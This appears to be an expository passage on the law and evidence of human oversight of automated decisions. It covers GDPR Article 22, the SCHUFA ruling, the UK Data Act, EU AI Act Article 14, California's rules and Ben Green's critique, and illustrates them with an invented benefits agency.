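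The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule simply by having somebody sign off on decisions. Regulators have tried to prevent this through guidance. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes Europe's data protection authorities, who said that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The British regulator said that a decision doesn't fall outside Article 22 just because someone has rubber-stamped it.

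On that reading, the agency made the four-second refusal solely by automated means. It can hardly rely on a contract or freely given consent, so it needs a law that authorises automated refusals. Without one, the refusal would be unlawful even if the woman had been ineligible.

Courts have also examined whether human review was more than a formality. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part to be little more than symbolic. Uber had built its own system, but Hennis (2026) points out in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that this made no difference, because Article 22 doesn't divide duties between a system's developer and its user.

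Nobody has defined how much human involvement is enough. A four-second review is too short and a careful 20-minute one is presumably enough, but an agency that allows two minutes has no set standard to check against. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 for contracts, so that a company could automate a decision even where a person could have made it. The change would not help a benefits agency, which has no contract with its claimants.

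### When the score is the decision

The German company SCHUFA scores people's creditworthiness and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general description of its method, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

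In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract (case C-634/21). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's final act counted, the applicant could get no explanation from either company: the credit agency, SCHUFA, would owe none because it hadn't decided, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

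If the benefits agency bought its scores from a company, the company could therefore be making automated decisions even though a caseworker signed every refusal. Under the judgment, this depends on how closely outcomes follow the score. The careful caseworker described earlier clears 610 of the 1,350 flags, so 55% of flags lead to refusal. The judgment would apply much more easily to the Polish job centres, where clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100.

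The Court set no percentage, and a percentage would be a crude test, because a caseworker who cleared flags at random would weaken the link between score and outcome without giving anyone a proper decision. The judgment concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so how it applies to an agency that builds its own model is less certain. Such an agency would still have to show that its caseworker's involvement was more than token.

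### Britain's version

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, a test that was previously in guidance and is now in statute. Article 22B limits such decisions mainly when they use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Article 22C sets out safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

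The default has therefore changed, and an organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it provides the safeguards. Samiul Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these include giving people information about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The caseworker's click still does not count as human involvement in the decision to refuse the woman's claim, but the agency may not have broken the law by automating that decision. If it used no special category data, its likely breach is that it treated the click as human involvement and so told her nothing about her rights under Article 22C. If the claim included medical evidence, the agency would also need her explicit consent or a legal basis that meets a stricter public interest test.

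The safeguards stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the model strongly influences that person. A claimant whose file a caseworker studied for ten minutes under the model's influence has none of the rights under Article 22C that she would have had if the system had refused her outright. She may have a right of appeal under benefits law, but data protection law no longer guarantees her one.

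Samiul Huq argues that an older duty can fill part of the gap. The duty, which Lord Diplock set out in the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, is to ask oneself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In that case, the education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to carry out a plan to abolish its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time for the new school year, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them.

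For an authority that uses a model, reasonable steps would include finding out whether the model is suitable and reliable, and the authority would have to inquire further the more it relied on the output. An agency that refused claims because the model flagged them, without learning that seven in ten flags are wrong, would be in a similar position to the minister.

Courts let an authority decide how much to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have believed that it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests a more searching review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once officials rely heavily on a model, its reliability becomes central to a rational decision. He may be right about an authority that never tested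 its model, but one that ran a single poor test could probably still satisfy a court, and few refused claimants can afford to bring the case.

### Overseeing a high-risk system

The EU AI Act regulates the system more than the individual decision. Its strictest duties cover high-risk systems, including those that public bodies use to assess eligibility for benefits. It divides those duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14 the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and supply it in a way that enables the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

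- understand its capacities and limits, and spot malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change this wording. They did delay the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Some systems that reach the market earlier get a grace period.

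The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. It also weakens a more general duty on organisations, which previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough and now have to take measures to support that understanding. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

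Even after December 2027, Article 14 wouldn't settle whether the woman's refusal was valid. The provider might have fully complied if the override button worked and the manual warned about automation bias. The agency, as deployer, has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A pace of four seconds per claim would be good evidence that it had not given them that support.

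Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person would wrongly accept 40% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would accept 16% of them. If the second checker knows what the first decided, or both are swayed by the same resemblance, they will accept more than 16%.

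The law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is deemed disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match does the most harm. Green describes research in which London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

### A duty about a state of mind

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that anyone will be able to enforce it.

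The duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls only on the provider, which is the wrong organisation because the bias arises in the deployer's office. Psychological research traces it partly to motivation and to how the work is organised. A software company can put a warning on the caseworker's screen, but it can't give her more than four seconds to review a case.

Proving that automation bias caused a refusal is even harder, because the claimant would have to show what an unbiased caseworker would have decided, and on many claims reasonable people would disagree about that. The caseworker may have trusted the flag too much, or she may have read the file, found the deposits suspicious and reached the same wrong answer. It is rarely possible to tell which happened from one decision (see the discussion of bias).

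The duty also covers only awareness of automation bias, and a provider could make every caseworker aware of it without making any of them less prone to it. The Pakistani doctors who followed planted errors had taken a course on judging AI output critically.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, and they ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of that bias directly. Most of the standards are unfinished, so there is still time to adopt the first suggestion. A standard would be easiest to enforce if it covered things an inspector can observe without having to prove what the reviewer was thinking: how many minutes she has per case, whether she needs a second signature to override, and how many seeded errors she catches.

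### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, which the state approved in September 2025, apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as housing, jobs, education and healthcare. A decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer meets three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

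The regulations apply to businesses, so they don't cover a public benefits agency. Suppose a large letting company used its own model to refuse the woman a flat, with the same four-second sign-off. The reviewer had the authority but looked only at the summary, so the reviewer fails the second condition. The company therefore had to notify the applicant before using the model, give her an explanation if she requested one, and let her opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result.

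These conditions are more precise than "meaningful", and a company can build a procedure around them. But they don't cover how well the reviewer does the job. The very reluctant reviewer described earlier, who clears only 21% of wrong flags, could satisfy all three.

### Before the decision or on request

The rules differ on when a person must be involved. Under the GDPR's main rule, a person must take part before the decision is made. Under Article 22C and California's appeal option, the system can make the decision, and a person becomes involved afterward if somebody asks.

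A person who reviews decisions before they take effect can prevent harm instead of compensating for it, and can protect people who would never complain. But she has to look at every case, which limits the time and attention she can give each one. A person who reviews decisions only on request sees far fewer cases, and the claimant brings an objection and often a document. An appeals officer is therefore more likely than the first caseworker to have information the model lacked, which seems to be what reviewers most need to catch errors.

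Green is sceptical of review on request because it relies on people whom the decision has already harmed to ask for it. Many of them lack the means or knowledge to do so, and a correction can take so long that the harm happens anyway. He also expects little from the reviewers, because people tend to override algorithms badly. This last objection is weaker for appeals, where the reviewer hears new information, than for reviews of the same file.

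An appeal can restore a payment, and usually the arrears, but it corrects only one case. If a claimant refused for irregular deposits wins her appeal because the deposits were gifts, the agency's other refusals for irregular deposits may also be wrong, but those claimants benefit only if someone reopens their claims.

Most people who could appeal may never do so. In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance mainly for older Americans, refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. The health research organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals and won, at least in part, 81.7% of the time. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower, but it would be surprising if the 88% that weren't appealed contained few mistakes. These figures cover every kind of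 refusal, including many made without a model.

Appeals can also widen a disparity. After the careful caseworker's review, the agency still wrongly refuses 228 people in group A and 152 in group B. Suppose that half of those in group A appeal but only a quarter of those in group B, and that four fifths of the appeals succeed:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 228 (3%) | 152 (8%) |
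| Appeal | 114 | 38 |
| Win | 91 | 30 |
| Still refused | 137 (1.8%) | 122 (6.4%) |

The appeals officer treated both groups alike and restored 121 people's benefits. Yet an eligible claimant in group B is now about 3.6 times as likely as one in group A to end up without the benefit, up from 2.67 times. Group B might appeal less because more of its members read the letter in a second language, can't take a morning off, assume the computer must be right, or don't know that a computer was involved.

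The agency can depend less on complaints by continuing to pay during an appeal, stating in the letter which fact led to the refusal, and checking a random sample of uncontested refusals.

### Why presence is not enough

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to make human involvement meaningful. According to Crick's summary of the committee's test in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output.

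This standard is more demanding than a check on how long the reviewer spends or what authority she has. The caseworker who spends 20 minutes on a claim may still fail it if she saw the flag first and read the file looking for reasons to agree. The committee's test could give an agency reason to have her record her own decision before she sees the flag. The evidence on this practice is mixed, however. The physicians who first judged heart sounds on their own abandoned many correct answers once they saw the AI's, so an independent first decision is easier to arrange than an independent final one.

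Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on her view in the time she has. He also thinks that focusing on the reviewer can lead people to overlook the person the decision is about, who may need to know that AI was involved, understand its role well enough to challenge it, and have somewhere to bring that challenge.

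The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) similarly warns that people are often unaware that AI affects them. It also criticises large developers for passing liability to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent harm. The committee's calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator are recommendations, not law. The government had two months to respond, and the campaign group Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

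### Green's case against oversight rules

The committee wanted human involvement to be more meaningful, but Green argues that governments should stop relying on it as their main protection. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and agency papers that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches to it. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement on a particular case.

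| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction, at least by the letter of the law |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | People often use their discretion to make decisions worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the documents defines it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

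The restriction on solely automated decisions also does not cover most controversial cases, because judges and social workers already make the final decision when they use risk scores. It may even encourage agencies to add superficial human review.

Green cites research on discretion in which people discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

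The documents that ask for meaningful input broadly agree that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. Green replies that judges can already disagree with algorithms and mostly do it badly. He considers the other two requirements either unlikely to improve decisions or extremely hard to achieve. The experiments on explanations described earlier partly support him.

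These problems make up the first flaw Green identifies, that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. This leads to the second flaw. If everyone believes a person will catch the mistakes, an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to defend, and that person takes the blame when the tool fails.

The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges kept their discretion. The company behind COMPAS, the score used in the Wisconsin case, acknowledged that the score could be wrong and encouraged staff to override it where appropriate. Each position is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that the seller, the court and the agency all rely on the judge to catch mistakes, and none of them has to show that the judge can tell a bad score from a good one.

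Green doesn't propose to ban algorithms or to leave them unsupervised. He wants institutions to do the work that policies now assign to individual reviewers, in two stages:

1. The agency justifies in writing why it should use an algorithm for this decision at all. If the tool violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, with or without a reviewer. Otherwise it must produce evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
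2. The agency publishes the justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

Under this scheme, the benefits agency would have had to show before launch that caseworkers could tell wrong flags from right ones in four seconds. It could not have shown this, so the woman's claim would have gone to someone with time to read her letter.

### Better oversight, or none

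The evidence is now less one-sided than Green's summary suggests. Green acknowledges that call screeners in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors, and later research found that they also halved the racial gap the tool would have produced on its own. The county had defended the tool by saying that workers used their own discretion. Green treats this defense as false reassurance, but it was at least partly true. A fairer summary is that reviewers with independent information can oversee an algorithm, but people can't be relied on to do so merely because a policy tells them to.

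One reply is that governments should design oversight better. Crick cites work by Johann Laux that focuses less on the reviewer than on the institution around her, including its incentives and its capacity to support her. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) says human involvement doesn't solve every problem but suggests how to use it well. It distinguishes people who only monitor a system, people who act once at the end, and people who exchange information with it throughout. It argues that the law should recognise these degrees of involvement and shouldn't scapegoat people for failures outside their control.

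Better design has limits at scale. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision as faithfully as if it were their own would not need to automate. This argument is persuasive for content moderation, where the volumes are enormous. The benefits agency can partly avoid the problem because it needs careful checks only on the flagged claims and a sample of the rest.

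Leaving people out entirely also causes harm, as it did when Michigan's MIDAS system accused people of fraud with nobody involved. Even a weak requirement gives claimants a named official they can call and courts someone they can question. If a government repealed its oversight rules before putting something like Green's scheme in place, agencies could keep using the model without the official.

Green would agree with much of this, since he rejects simply abandoning oversight and accepts any form of it that has evidence behind it. He disagrees about untested arrangements. Most current rules let the agency use one as long as it assigns a reviewer, while Green would make the agency wait until the arrangement has been tested.

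Waiting for evidence can also do harm, because the old procedure has usually not been tested and may be worse. Caseworkers at the invented agency would find far fewer ineligible claims if they picked files at random instead of using the flags. Requiring evidence only for the new procedure will sometimes protect bad human decisions. Green's demand is still practical if regulators accept a modest test with seeded errors and don't insist on a trial that measures long-term effects.

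Public approval is the less convincing stage. Most voters never claim the benefit and might approve a harsh fraud model, and group B is only a fifth of the claimants. Publication would let journalists and claimants' groups find the flaws, which is valuable whatever the result of the vote. But people at risk from a popular model need rights that a majority can't remove.

### Is anyone owed a human decision?

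The arguments for human review so far have been about its results. Some people believe that an official owes them a human decision even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Article 22 of the GDPR contains no exception for accurate models, so its drafters may have shared this view.

Reuben Binns makes the philosophical argument from individual justice, the idea that an official should judge each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A model can only generalise, since its score for the woman with irregular deposits is based on the outcomes of earlier claimants with irregular deposits. On this view, making the model more accurate doesn't help, because her score would still be based on other people.

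Caseworkers also generalise. One who has seen many people hide cash earnings will be suspicious of irregular deposits before she opens the file. But unlike a model, she can ask why the money came and change her mind because of an answer that no form has a field for. A caseworker who reads only the model's inputs, or who has only four seconds, can't do that. Binns's argument therefore supports having a person in the process only if that person listens to the claimant rather than just signing the decision.

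The law professor Aziz Huq (not Samiul Huq, who made the argument about *Tameside*) argued in 2020 against a general right to a human decision. He considered accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual treatment, and harm to others as possible grounds for the right, and found that none justified it in general. He proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A model is well calibrated if about 95% of the claims it scores at 0.95 are ineligible.

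His position is attractive when the model makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers. Suppose that, for a simple benefit, the model alone would wrongly refuse 2% of the 9,500 eligible claimants and caseworkers alone would wrongly refuse 5%. Having a person decide every case would then mean 475 wrongful refusals instead of 190. It is hard to see how the agency could claim that this showed the extra 285 people more respect.

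Green takes a position between the two. He accepts that a general right may be inadvisable, but holds that decisions involving ethical and contextual judgement need a human. A more accurate program is better at determining whether a claimant's savings are below a legal limit, because that is a question of fact. But nobody can say that a model is more accurate at judging whether she had a good reason to miss an appointment without first deciding what counts as a good reason. The official who decides that should be able to hear her explanation.

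Calibration also leaves some people without a remedy. Under the thresholds derived from Chow's rule, the model refused 100 claims with a score of 0.95, and about five of those claimants were eligible. The model was perfectly calibrated, so by Aziz Huq's standard the five have no complaint. Yet each of them may have a letter that would prove the claim in a minute. The agency can correct these errors without having a person decide all 10,000 claims, but it needs a reviewer with the time to read the letter and the authority to pay, and it has to tell those five people that the reviewer exists.
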